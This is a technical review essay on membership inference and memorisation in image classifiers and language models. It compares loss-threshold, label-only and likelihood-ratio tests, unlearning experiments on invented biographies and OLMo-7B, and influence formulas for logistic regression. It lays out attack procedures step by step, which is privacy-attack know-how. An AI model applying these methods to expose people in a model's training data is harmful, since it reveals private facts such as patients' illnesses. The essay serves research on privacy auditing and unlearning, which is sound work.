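In linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs to a number by minimising squared error, the effect of training on an example has an exact formula. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) uses it in this form:

$$e_i = (1 - h_i)\, e_{-i}$$

Here *e*ᵢ is the model's error on example *i* after training on all the data, *e*₋ᵢ is its error on the same example after training on everything else, and *h*ᵢ is the example's leverage, which lies between 0 and 1. If the error without the example is 2 and its leverage is 0.5, training on it halves the error, and the squared-error loss falls from 4 to 1. If its leverage is 0.01, the loss falls only to 3.92. Training on an example never raises its loss in this setting, which is the first thing the view requires.

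The formula also shows the main problem with the view. A third example, with an error of 0.1 when the model isn't trained on it and a leverage of 0.01, ends with a loss of about 0.0098. This is by far the lowest loss of the three, but training on the example barely changed its error.

Memorised examples can lie close to the decision boundary even though training examples in general lie far from it. Suppose an ordinary cat image has a logit margin of 9 in networks that never trained on it and 10 in networks that did, while a dog image labelled "cat" has margins of −3 and 2. Training on these examples raises their average margin from 3 to 6, which puts them farther from the boundary on average. The dog's margin rises by 5 and the cat's by only 1, but the dog is still closer to the boundary.

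### The loss-threshold test

The difference between trained and unseen examples matters for privacy. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a particular illness, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training set has learned that the person has the illness. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, described membership inference as a game:

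1. Draw a training set at random from some population and train a model on it.
2. Flip a coin. On heads, pick an example from the training set, and on tails, draw a new one from the population.
3. Give the attacker the example and access to the model, and ask which way the coin fell.

The attacker's advantage is the share of training examples they correctly identify minus the share of new examples they mistake for training examples. Guessing gives 0, and a perfect attack gives 1.

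Suppose the loss can never exceed some number *B*. A simple attacker looks up the loss on the example and answers "new" with probability loss/*B*. Averaged over many rounds, the attacker's advantage is then

$$\mathrm{Adv} = \frac{L_{\text{new}} - L_{\text{train}}}{B}$$

where the two *L*s are the average losses on new and training examples. If the loss simply counts mistakes, *B* is 1 and the advantage equals the gap between training and test accuracy. A network with 100% accuracy on its training data and 60% on new data gives the attacker an advantage of 0.4, which means a correct answer 70% of the time. The proof uses only averages, so it supports a claim about the two groups and not about any one example.

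Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so for image networks Yeom and colleagues used a threshold instead. The attacker calls an example a training example if its loss is below the average training loss, a figure that developers often publish. This takes one query, whereas an earlier attack by Shokri and colleagues required training many shadow models, which imitate the target model on similar data. In tests where half the images were training images, the threshold attack found more than 99% of the training images. The share of flagged images that were training images was 50.5% for handwritten digits, 69.4% for CIFAR-10 and 87.4% for CIFAR-100. With the shadow-model attack, this share was only slightly higher on the first two, at 51.7% and 72–74%, but exceeded 99% on CIFAR-100.

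A large gap in loss is enough for this attack to work, but a model can also leak its training data without one. Yeom and colleagues changed the training procedure to add three scrambled images for each training image, with labels that only someone holding a secret key could predict. An attacker with the key could then identify nearly all the training images, which would not have been possible from the ordinary loss on each image. The networks' accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.7 points.

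### Why a low loss is weak evidence about one example

The loss test now serves mainly as a baseline. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, calculate that on CIFAR-10 it wrongly flagged about 44% of the images that were not in the training set. If only one candidate in ten had been a training image, 20% of the flagged images would have been training images. They also note that most research on these attacks has used networks that overfit. In 27 of the 37 combinations of attack and dataset that they could check, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by more than ten percentage points. On a dataset of shopping records, *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) found that no threshold on the loss could bring the share of false alarms below 10%.

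Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, show that in image classifiers most training images and most new images have a low loss, so the two groups overlap heavily there. Nearly all the images with a high loss are new. A low loss is therefore poor evidence that the network trained on an image, although a high loss is good evidence that it did not.

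Loss works well as a measure of the whole network. For ten network designs and four datasets, Dodd and colleagues calculated the share of new images whose loss was higher than that of 99.9% of the training images. This share alone predicted the success rate of the much stronger attack by Carlini and colleagues, with a typical error of 0.036. The training images most vulnerable to the stronger attack had a low loss in the network under attack but a high loss in networks that had not trained on them.

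Two images can also reach the same low loss in different ways. In *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) compared training and new images that all had a final loss below 0.02. On average, the network settled on its answer at epoch 26 for the new images and epoch 35 for the training images. The new images were easier, while the network reached a low loss on the training images gradually. An attack that used the whole history of the loss identified 5.3% of the training images in CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of new images. It found at least six times as many training images as the other attacks they tried.

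The loss test also finds different examples from the stronger tests. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, set seven attacks to the same false-alarm rate, the images caught by the loss test overlapped little with those caught by any other attack. Newer tests compare each example's loss with the loss expected if the model had not trained on it, as *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* explains. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) looks for training examples near the decision boundary. It hypothesises that a confident answer is most likely to come from memorisation when a comparison model would not be confident.

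### Testing membership from the predicted class alone

Developers can hide a model's probabilities and return only the predicted class, which rules out the loss test. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, replaced confidence with distance to the decision boundary. In logistic regression with two classes, the distance is the logit-scaled confidence divided by the length of the weight vector. A confidence of 0.95 has a logit-scaled value of 2.94, so if the weight vector has length 2, the example is 1.47 from the boundary. Distance and confidence then put examples in the same order, and the researchers expected roughly the same to hold for deep networks. Their test has four steps:

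1. If the network misclassifies the example, set its distance to zero.
2. Otherwise, start from a random image that the network puts in another class, and move along the boundary towards the example, using only the predicted classes as a guide.
3. Measure the distance from the example to the closest boundary point found.
4. Call it a training example if the distance is above a threshold chosen with a shadow model.

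The table gives the percentage of images that each test correctly identified as training images or new ones, when half were training images. The baseline test labels every correctly classified image a training image and every misclassified image new.

| Test | CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.5 | 53.2 |
| Confidence | 88.1 | 55.7 |
| Boundary distance | 88.0 | 57.8 |
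| Boundary distance and shifted copies | 89.2 | 58.7 |

Distance to the decision boundary did as well as confidence on CIFAR-100 and slightly better on the digits. But on CIFAR-100 the baseline accounts for most of that success, and distance adds only 4.5 points. The researchers trained the networks on small datasets, 30,000 images and 1,000 digits, because earlier attacks had succeeded in such settings.

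The results are stronger evidence that distance and confidence carry much the same information. Choquette-Choo and colleagues tried a defence that alters a network's probabilities without changing its predicted classes. On the digits, the confidence test fell to 50%, no better than guessing, while the distance test stayed at 57.8%. In another experiment, they trained networks on shifted copies of 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy on new images rose from 49.7% to 58.7%, and the distance test became less accurate, but a test based on whether the network also classified shifted copies correctly became more accurate. The networks still responded differently to their training images, but distance captured the difference less well.

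*Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) also found that training examples typically lie farther from the boundary than new ones. The distance measured for a single image is less reliable. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) reports that this distance depends heavily on the random starting image, and that the standard search missed the best boundary point for more than half of the images. Searching towards each rival class separately fixed this for almost all of them.

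The search also takes many queries. Choquette-Choo and colleagues needed about 2,500 per image to match the confidence test. Newer versions learn typical distances from shadow models and need about 10 to 50, according to *XposedMIA* (2026). Using fewer queries would not fix the other weakness, described in *OSLO* (2024), that existing label-only tests identify few training examples when they must avoid false alarms.

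### Why a confident answer might be hard to remove

Membership tests aim to detect whether a network trained on an example. The claim that a low loss marks a deeply learned example is stronger, and the best argument for it comes from unlearning. A common unlearning method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse to raise the loss on the examples to be removed. Suppose a model gives one answer a confidence of 0.9 and another 0.999. To bring each down to 0.5, gradient ascent has to reduce the logit-scaled confidence by 2.2 for the first and 6.9 for the second. The second answer's gradient also starts a hundred times smaller, because the gradient with respect to the labelled class's score has size 1−*p*. The gradient grows as the confidence falls, so the second answer takes longer to remove but can still be removed. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025)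 compares the examples that are hardest to unlearn to long-term memories.

Evidence often cited for this view comes from language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) tested whether facts that appear more often in the training data are harder to remove from a trained model.

### Ten thousand invented biographies

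For their controlled experiment, Krishnan and colleagues invented 10,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They wrote a short biography of each person from randomly chosen templates, along with 60,000 questions and answers about these details. They then divided the people into four groups:

- Half were in the retain group, whose details the model should keep.
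- About a sixth were in the high-count group, with ten times as many biographies. The extra ones used freshly chosen templates but gave the same facts.
- About a sixth were in the low-count group.
- The remaining sixth, the utility group, served to measure damage to other knowledge.

They trained four GPT-2 models from scratch, with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters, for 100 epochs. The training data included every biography but only the retain group's questions, so the models had to answer the other questions using the biographies. The models completed biographies with about 99% accuracy, measured by overlap with the correct text. They learned to answer questions about the high-count people sooner, but by the end of training, accuracy on the unseen questions was around 80% for all the groups.

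The researchers then tried to remove one detail at a time, such as the employer, for either the high-count or the low-count people. They trained only on questions and answers, and included the retain group's questions to preserve other abilities. They compared gradient ascent with refusal training, which teaches the model to reply "I don't know", and with a preference-based method that stops lowering an answer's probability once the answer is improbable.

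In the 20-million-parameter model, removing employers brought accuracy on the targeted questions below 20% for both the high-count and low-count people, so unlearning seemed to have worked equally well for both groups. But when the researchers asked the model to complete a biography up to the employer's name, it retained about 20 points more accuracy for the high-count people. Unlearning also reduced accuracy for the utility group by about 25% on questions and 10% on biographies.

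The preference-based method gave similar results, but refusal training didn't. Biography accuracy under refusal training never fell below 98% for either group, so there was no difference between them to attribute to frequency. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models had never seen the words "I don't know" in training and probably just memorised them as a response to the questions.

The frequency effect appeared at every model size. Larger models were also better at giving wrong answers to the targeted questions while still completing the biographies correctly. It therefore seems easier in larger models to suppress a fact in answers to one kind of question without removing it.

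### Real facts in OLMo-7B

Krishnan and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model whose training text is public. Their questions covered capital cities, book authors, and a mixture of facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, they counted how often its two parts, such as a country and its capital, appeared within 200 tokens of each other in the training text. They sorted the facts into three equal groups by this count and removed 100 facts from either the most or the least frequent group, using the middle group as the retain set. Facts in the most frequent group were at least 100 times as common as those in the least frequent group.

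The researchers checked the results with reworded questions and with a test that compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" for a stated answer. For a similar loss of general ability, OLMo kept more of the frequent facts than of the rare ones. Its written answers about frequent facts sometimes got much worse, but even then its score on the true-or-false test did not fall below 99%. Rare facts did worse on both tests in every experiment. The researchers did not control frequency this time, and common facts may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as being linked to more of what the model knows, so the invented biographies are better evidence that frequency itself makes the difference.

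### Frequency is not confidence

Krishnan and colleagues hypothesize that repetition strengthens the model's "belief" in a fact, which makes the fact harder to remove. If so, and if confidence measures the strength of that belief, high confidence should predict that an example is hard to remove. But they varied frequency, not confidence, and didn't measure belief separately. By the end of training, the models answered questions about high-count and low-count people about equally well, so final accuracy barely reflected whatever repetition had strengthened. Confidence might have reflected it, but we can't tell from this experiment.

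The more serious objection is that a model learns a frequent fact strongly because many examples state it. Suppose ten biographies state that a woman works for a certain company. Each biography has a memorisation score close to 0, as near-identical photographs do, because the model can learn her employer from the others. If only one biography mentions her employer, its score may be close to 1. Repetition therefore makes the fact harder to remove but makes the model less dependent on each example. Someone who takes "deeply learned" to mean that the model depends on a particular example would pick out the biographies whose facts are rarely repeated.

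The difference affects what unlearning should achieve. If a company has to delete one of the ten biographies, a model retrained without it would still learn the woman's employer from the other nine, so an unlearning method that left the fact in place would be correct. Krishnan and colleagues wanted the model to lose the fact altogether and judged success by how far accuracy fell, not by comparison with a retrained model.

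Dodd and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary text. They trained five GPT-2 models, with 10 million to about 1 billion parameters, on web pages. Losses on training texts and new texts had nearly identical distributions, unlike the image classifiers' losses. The researchers attribute this similarity partly to near-duplicates, since a model that has read many similar passages already predicts a new one well. They also note that the loss on a text is an average over many tokens, most of which do not indicate whether the model trained on that text. A low loss on a passage may therefore reflect how common its content is.

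Features of the training data other than frequency may also matter. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) argues that how the data express a piece of knowledge may strongly affect how hard it is to unlearn. To test directly whether high confidence marks deep learning, researchers would need to compare facts that appear equally often and in similar wording but that the model predicts with different confidence.

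## The view that one model's confidence says little without a comparison model

A trained network's confidence on an example reflects both what it learned from that example and what it learned from the rest of the data. Proponents of this view argue that one network isn't enough to separate the two. To measure what an example taught, they compare networks that trained on it with networks that didn't.

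### Four photographs with and without training

The table gives invented figures for four photographs, all labelled "cat". The last column is the rise in logit-scaled confidence.

| Photograph | Confidence when trained on | Confidence when held out | Rise in logit-scaled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.9 |
| Unusual cat with a near-identical copy in the training set | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.4 |
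| Dog mislabelled "cat" | 0.90 | 0.02 | 6.1 |
| Cat of a rare breed, well fitted | 0.997 | 0.20 | 7.2 |

The typical cat and the rare breed differ by only 0.001 in confidence after training, but by almost 0.8 when each is held out. Using low confidence as a sign of memorisation would correctly pick out the mislabelled dog but miss the rare breed. The typical cat would rank first if high confidence were taken as a sign of deep learning, although the network would recognise it almost as well without training on that photograph.

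The duplicated cat's held-out confidence applies only if one copy is deleted. Deleting both copies might lower the confidence to 0.15, so a comparison model has to leave out exactly the data someone plans to delete.

Real networks give similar results. Carlini and colleagues trained a network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured its loss on those and on 25,000 others. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were training images, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. All of the 1% with the highest loss were images the network had not trained on. The network's loss on the lowest-loss images would have been low even if it had not trained on them.

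### How both earlier readings can hold

Training raised the confidence on all four photographs, yet the mislabelled dog finished with the lowest confidence after the second-largest rise. Linear regression shows when this will happen. There, the error on an example after training is (1−*h*) times the error without it, where *h* is the example's leverage. Rearranging gives the amount by which training on the example reduced its error:

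$$e_{-i} - e_i = \frac{h_i}{1-h_i}\, e_i$$

Among examples with the same leverage, the reduction in error is proportional to the error that remains. Training therefore changed the worst-fitted examples most, and low confidence is a good sign of dependence. When leverage varies, the order can reverse. Training reduced the error by about 0.01 for an example with a leverage of 0.01 and a remaining error of 1, but by 3.8 for an example with a leverage of 0.95 and a remaining error of 0.2.

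The rare breed is like the high-leverage example. Few other photographs constrain how the network treats its features, so training can fit it almost completely. The mislabelled dog is harder to fit because it resembles many correctly labelled dogs, whose gradients oppose its own. The network's prediction for each photograph depends heavily on having that photograph in the training set, but its confidence is low only for the mislabelled dog.

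### The likelihood-ratio test

Carlini and colleagues turned the comparison into a membership test, the likelihood-ratio attack:

1. Train many comparison models, each on a random half of the available data. With 256 models, 128 will have trained on any given example and 128 will not.
2. Record the logit-scaled confidence that each of these models gives to the example.
3. Fit one bell curve to the values from the models that trained on the example and another to the values from those that didn't. This takes two means and two variances.
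4. Compute the logit-scaled confidence that the model under test gives to the example.
5. Divide the height of the "trained" curve at that value by the height of the "held out" curve. If the ratio is above a threshold, conclude that the model trained on the example.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma justifies the last step. A threshold on the ratio of the two likelihoods finds at least as many true cases as any other test with the same rate of false alarms. This holds exactly only if the curves are right, so the researchers used logit-scaled confidence.

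Suppose a network gives both the typical cat and the rare breed a confidence of 0.997, or 5.8 after scaling. For the typical cat, the trained and held-out curves have means of 6.2 and 5.3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The ratio of the trained curve's height to the held-out curve's height at 5.8 is about 1.05, so the confidence is almost no evidence that the network trained on the photograph. For the rare breed, the means are 5.8 and −1.4, the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, and the ratio is about 150,000. If the mislabelled dog has a confidence of 0.90, means of 2.2 and −3.9, and the same standard deviations as the rare breed, its ratio is about 5,900. A loss threshold would treat the dog as the least likely of the three to be a training example, even though its ratio is far higher than the typical cat's.

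The first two rows of the table give the percentage of training examples that each test found when it was allowed to flag one in a thousand new examples by mistake. The last two rows give accuracy when half the candidates were training examples. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 language model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia text.

| Measure and test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | WikiText |
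|---|---|---|---|
| Found at 0.1% false alarms, loss threshold | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Found at 0.1% false alarms, likelihood ratio | 8.4 | 27.6 | 1.4 |
| Accuracy, loss threshold | 59.4 | 78.0 | 50.0 |
| Accuracy, likelihood ratio | 63.8 | 82.6 | 65.6 |

On the image datasets the two tests have similar accuracy, but the loss threshold, unlike the other test, can't identify any training image with near certainty. Carlini and colleagues argue that this difference matters more for privacy than accuracy does, because an attacker who can reliably expose a few patients is more dangerous than one who does slightly better than chance on everybody.

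They also built up the test in stages on CIFAR-10, and refining the signal from one model barely helped until they had other models to compare it with. With a single loss threshold for all images, adding logit scaling and queries on mirrored and shifted copies of each image raised the share of training images found at a 0.1% false alarm rate only from 0.0% to 0.1%. When they instead gave each image its own threshold, midway between its average loss in models that had trained on it and in models that hadn't, the share rose to 1.7%. Adding logit scaling brought it to 1.9%, bell curves to 5.6%, and the extra copies to 8.4%.

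Comparison also shows that most images have little effect on the model. The researchers measured the gap between the two curves as the difference in means divided by the sum of the standard deviations. For ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the gaps clustered tightly around 0. The researchers also inserted 1,000 images from other sources into the training set. The gaps were somewhat larger for ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes, larger still for CIFAR-100 images with random labels, and largest for CIFAR-10 images with random labels.

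### The test and the memorisation score

The likelihood ratio is closely related to the memorisation score. If an attacker knows the rest of the training set and answers "training example" whenever the model classifies the example correctly, the attacker's rate of correct identifications minus the rate of false alarms is exactly the memorisation score. *Why Train More?* (Choi, Tople and colleagues, 2023) proved a lower limit on an attacker's advantage that depends on the memorisation score, and also proved that the number of comparison models needed falls as the score rises.

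Their experiments on image classifiers support this. With fewer than 20 comparison models, they identified all the highly memorised examples at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Matching this for randomly chosen examples often took more than 200. Attacks also worked better on highly memorised examples than on random examples from an unusual source or an under-represented group, so being unusual does not by itself make an example vulnerable. But they selected the highly memorised examples with Feldman and Zhang's procedure, which itself trains many models, so only someone who already has the memorisation scores can get by with so few comparison models.

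The likelihood ratio can also detect dependence that the memorisation score misses. Removing an example from training might lower the model's confidence on it from 0.99 to 0.6 without changing the predicted class. The logit-scaled confidence would then fall from 4.6 to 0.4, clearly separating the two curves unless they were very wide.

### How reliable the test is

The test is weaker on models that fit their training data less tightly. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with heavier use of techniques that limit overfitting, such as adding altered copies of the training images and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They also adapted networks that had already learned from a larger dataset. Both changes substantially reduced the number of training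 examples the test could find, without lowering accuracy on new images. This isn't necessarily a flaw in the test, since such networks may depend less on individual examples.

Their results on reliability are more of a problem. An outside attacker can't set the threshold using the model under attack, because that requires knowing which examples it trained on. When the researchers set it using the comparison models alone, the false-alarm rate drifted from its target, and the share of flagged examples that were really training examples often dropped from nearly 100% to much less. Even without drift, this share depends on how common training examples are among the candidates. If a test finds 8.4% of training examples at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, about 99% of the examples it flags are training examples when half the candidates are. The share falls to about 90% when one in ten candidates is a training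 example, and to 46% when one in a hundred is.

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues also found that the examples flagged at very low false-alarm rates changed a lot between training runs. They cite an earlier comparison of six attacks in which the examples flagged in both of two runs made up less than 40% of those flagged in either. A plain loss threshold was consistent between runs, but only in repeating the same mistakes. Ranking examples by their likelihood ratios was more stable than flagging them, though the very top of the ranking still changed between runs. The ranking is therefore safer than the list of flagged examples for measuring how much a network depends on each example.

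### Language models with up to a billion parameters

Training hundreds of comparison models is far harder for language models, so until recently researchers couldn't tell whether membership tests did badly on them because the tests were too crude or because the models revealed little about which texts they had trained on. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to about 1 billion parameters, on web text. Most of their tests used 128 comparison models, and each text was in the training data of half of them.

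They first followed normal training practice, with one pass through the data and 20 training tokens per parameter. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random new one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUC did not rise or fall steadily with model size. It was highest, at 0.699, for the model with 85 million parameters and lowest, at 0.547, for the one with 489 million. The billion-parameter model reached 0.553.

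More comparison models would probably not have helped much. In a model with 140 million parameters, doubling the number that had trained on each text from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Changing how the models trained had a larger effect:

- Two passes through half the data gave an AUC of 0.744 for a 44-million-parameter model, against 0.620 for one pass through all of it.
- Over ten passes, the AUC for the 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797.
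- With a single pass, the same size of model reached 0.753 when it trained on about a million texts, and stayed below 0.7 when it trained on far fewer or far more.

This suggests that training a model once on a typical text, among millions of others, has only a small effect on its loss on that text. It fits Dodd and colleagues' earlier observation that GPT-2 models have nearly the same distribution of loss on training texts as on new ones.

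Hayes and colleagues then checked whether the test gives a stable answer about a particular text. They trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same roughly 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed that set the order of the data, and tested every copy against the same set of comparison models. The AUC hardly changed, at 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007, but decisions about individual texts varied a great deal. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the decisions for about 18% of the training texts were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, with the copies split about evenly between the two answers.

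Part of the explanation may be the order of training. In a 140-million-parameter model, longer texts and texts that came late in training were easier to identify as training data, and the model seemed to have partly forgotten earlier texts. The same text may therefore have a clear effect on one copy of a model and almost none on another, although both trained on it. Comparison models give the range of values to expect with and without training on a text, but when the two ranges overlap, they can't show whether one particular model trained on it.

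### Comparing prompts instead of models

For the largest language models, retraining is out of the question for nearly everyone. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, replaced the comparison between models with a comparison between prompts to one model. They split a training passage into a prefix *p* and a suffix *s*. Earlier work counted the passage as memorised if the model was likely to produce *s* after *p*. But a model might complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" just because the name is a common placeholder. The prior-aware metric therefore has two conditions:

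$$P(s \mid p) > m \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > n$$

Here *P*(*s*) is the model's average probability for the suffix after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. The researchers estimated it from 5,000 random prompts. If the model gives a suffix a probability of 0.3 after its own prefix and 0.1 on average after random ones, the ratio is 3. If the average is instead 0.0001, the ratio is 3,000, and the suffix is strongly tied to that prefix.

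To check the ratio against retraining, Tiwari and colleagues chose 50 WikiText passages that ended in names, some common and some rare. They trained a GPT-2 model on all the passages, then retrained it 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. The ratio correlated at 0.71 with the effect of leaving out the passage. The sample is small, but the experiment directly tests whether one model can replace the comparison with a retrained one.

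They then applied the metric to two families of models with known training data, Llama and OPT. In the largest models, 55% to 90% of the passages that the older criterion labelled as memorised failed the new one. The figure was highest for short suffixes consisting of a name. Even in a set of passages that occur only once in the training data, about 40% failed. As models grew, the number of memorised passages rose but their share of all reproducible passages generally fell, which suggests that larger models produce a larger share of this text from general patterns.

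The metric still doesn't use a comparison model that never saw the passage, so a high ratio can be misleading. After "The capital of France is", a model will give "Paris" a high probability, while random prefixes will rarely make "Paris" likely. The ratio is therefore high, even though a model trained without that exact sentence would complete it just as well. Tiwari and colleagues reduce the problem by setting the threshold *n* to the average ratio for text known to be easy to predict, recomputed for each model. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee any particular rate of false alarms. They recommend the ratio for ranking passages, since training on a passage may raise *P*(*s*) as well as *P*(*s* | *p*) and so compress the highest scores. They tested it only on base models, before the training that turns them into assistants, which would change what counts as a typical prompt.

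### What confidence leaves out in logistic regression

In logistic regression, we can approximate the effect of removing an example without retraining, using a formula that includes information that confidence omits. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1. The example's margin is *y* times the score *w*·*x*, and its confidence *p* is 1/(1+*e*^(−margin)), so with two classes the margin equals the logit-scaled confidence. Training minimises the sum of the losses plus an L2 penalty, (λ/2)‖*w*‖², which keeps the weights small.

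The calculation uses a Newton step, which replaces the objective with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature at the current weights, then moves to the quadratic's minimum. The curvature is the Hessian *H*, the matrix of second derivatives of the objective, including the penalty.

1. At the trained weights, the gradients of all the losses and the penalty sum to zero. The example's own loss contributes −(1−*p*)*yx*. Without it, the remaining gradient is (1−*p*)*yx*.
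2. The example's loss contributes *p*(1−*p*)*xx*ᵀ to the Hessian, so the Hessian without it is *H* − *p*(1−*p*)*xx*ᵀ.
3. The Newton step is minus the inverse of the new Hessian times the new gradient.
4. A standard identity for such inverses, the Sherman–Morrison formula, gives (*H* − *p*(1−*p*)*xx*ᵀ)⁻¹*x* = *H*⁻¹*x* / (1 − *p*(1−*p*)*h*), where *h* = *x*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*x*.
5. Multiplying the step by *yx* gives the change in the example's own margin, which falls by

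$$\Delta = \frac{(1-p)\,h}{1 - p(1-p)\,h}$$

The factor 1−*p* is the size of the example's gradient, which we can compute from its confidence. The example's leverage, *h*, does not appear in the model's output. The denominator accounts for the curvature lost when the example is removed, and it is always positive because *H* includes that curvature. Unlike leverage in linear regression, *h* can exceed 1, but *p*(1−*p*)*h* cannot.

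| Example | Confidence | Leverage *h* | Margin | Fall in margin | Confidence after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, well fitted | 0.95 | 15 | 2.94 | 2.61 | 0.58 |
| Ambiguous, with many similar examples | 0.80 | 0.5 | 1.39 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Typical | 0.95 | 0.5 | 2.94 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

The rare example starts with higher confidence than the ambiguous one, and its confidence falls much further. The rare and typical examples have identical confidence, loss and margin, so no function of those numbers could distinguish them.

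The formula can be checked on an example that shares no features with any other. Apart from the example itself, only the penalty constrains the weights on its features. At a confidence of 0.95 its leverage is 15.5, and the formula removes its whole margin, leaving a confidence of 0.50. Retraining without the example would give exactly the same result, because the remaining data contain nothing about its features. The rare example in the table has a leverage of 15, so the other examples contribute only a little to its margin.

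Cui (2026), in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, gives an equivalent relation for a broad class of linear models, with roots in statistical work of the 1970s and 1980s. Cui studied random data in which the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, and measured an example's influence by how far removing it moves all the weights. The features are independent and equally spread out, so every example has almost the same leverage. It follows from Cui's formula that influence in logistic regression is then (1−*p*)² times a constant, so the least confident examples are the most influential.

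Distance to the boundary is less informative in the same setting. Cui grouped examples by their distance from the boundary of a model that had not trained on them. Average influence fell with distance, as expected from the support-vector argument. But at any distance, a large group of examples had low influence and a smaller group had high influence, and the gap between them widened with distance. The high-influence examples were mostly on the wrong side of the boundary for their label, which can't be determined from a distance that ignores the label.

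Photographs are less uniform than Cui's random data. Some kinds appear thousands of times in a training set and others once, so leverage varies widely. It is highest for the rare examples that a network is most likely to memorise.

### Why the formula is less reliable for deep networks

The Newton step assumes that the weights sit at the objective's only minimum. Deep networks have many minima, and training usually stops before reaching one. The objective has almost no curvature in some directions of weight space and may curve downwards in others, so the inverse Hessian can be enormous or even give a negative leverage. Cui expects leave-one-out effects to be much more brittle in networks, and cites experimental evidence for this.

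High confidence makes the calculation even harder. At a confidence of 0.99999 the gradient is 0.00001, so the margin will fall by 5 only if the leverage is about 83,000. The denominator is then close to zero, so a small relative error in the leverage can greatly change the answer. Many training images in a fully fitted network have confidences in this range.

One way to avoid these problems is to freeze the earlier layers and apply the formula only to the last layer, where the objective has a single minimum. Cui's tests on handwritten digits and chest X-rays did this, using features from a network trained on separate data. But if the network has already trained on the example, the frozen features already reflect that example. Feldman and Zhang's last-layer shortcut missed nearly all the memorised images for this reason. The formula also handles one example at a time, so it can understate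 the effect of deleting near-copies together.

### What comparison models cost

People who use confidence or loss because it takes little compute can accept all of this and still object to the compute needed for comparison models. A likelihood-ratio test with 256 models needs 256 training runs. Carlini and colleagues could train a CIFAR-10 network in six minutes, so training all 256 one after another would take about 26 hours, and the same models can be used to test every image in the dataset. The same number of runs for a large commercial model would be unaffordable.

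Several methods reduce the computation that comparison models require. Carlini and colleagues found little benefit beyond 64 models. They also tried a version that uses only models that never trained on the example. Anyone can train these before knowing which examples to test, and this version found at most 20% fewer training examples than the full one. The comparison models also don't have to match the target exactly. When the target was a ResNet-34 network, using a smaller or larger relative for the comparison models lowered the share of training images found from 5% to 4%. The loss-history attack by Liu and colleagues trains one imitation of the target. It then trains further copies on the outputs of both models and saves them at every epoch, as a substitute for the loss history that an outsider can't see.

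*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* describes a test that can work with a single comparison model because it also compares the example with others from the same population. Fewer models may still mean a weaker test, since the likelihood-ratio test could reach a substantially higher AUC when Hayes and colleagues ran both on language models. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues need no comparison models for the signal that takes the least computation, the ratio of a model's average loss on test data to its average loss on training data. This ratio closely tracks how well the likelihood-ratio test will do on the model as a whole, but it doesn't distinguish between individual examples.

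The cost argument is especially strong for unlearning. Retraining without the forget set takes one run, so a company that trains 256 models to find out how strongly its network depends on a few photographs has spent far more than it hoped to save. The expense makes sense only for a company that can reuse the models for many deletion requests, or for a researcher checking whether a signal that needs less compute works. Confidence takes almost no compute, and even a rough ranking of examples by confidence could be useful to a company handling deletion requests. But the ranking would tend to miss rare, well-fitted examples, which are among those whose removal changes the network's answers most.

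## Does confidence rank examples in the order that retraining gives?

On small image datasets, researchers can train enough networks to compute memorisation scores and check how closely a ranking by confidence follows them. They usually compare the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which uses only each example's position in each order and runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. The correlation between confidence and the memorisation score should be close to −1 if low confidence marks the examples that a network depends on, and positive if high confidence marks them.

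### Correlations for five proxies

Zhao and colleagues made this comparison in their benchmark of vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and combine information across them. They tested two, ViT-Small and Swin-Tiny, both pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the CIFAR images. They compared the results with earlier ones for two ResNets, which are widely used convolutional networks.

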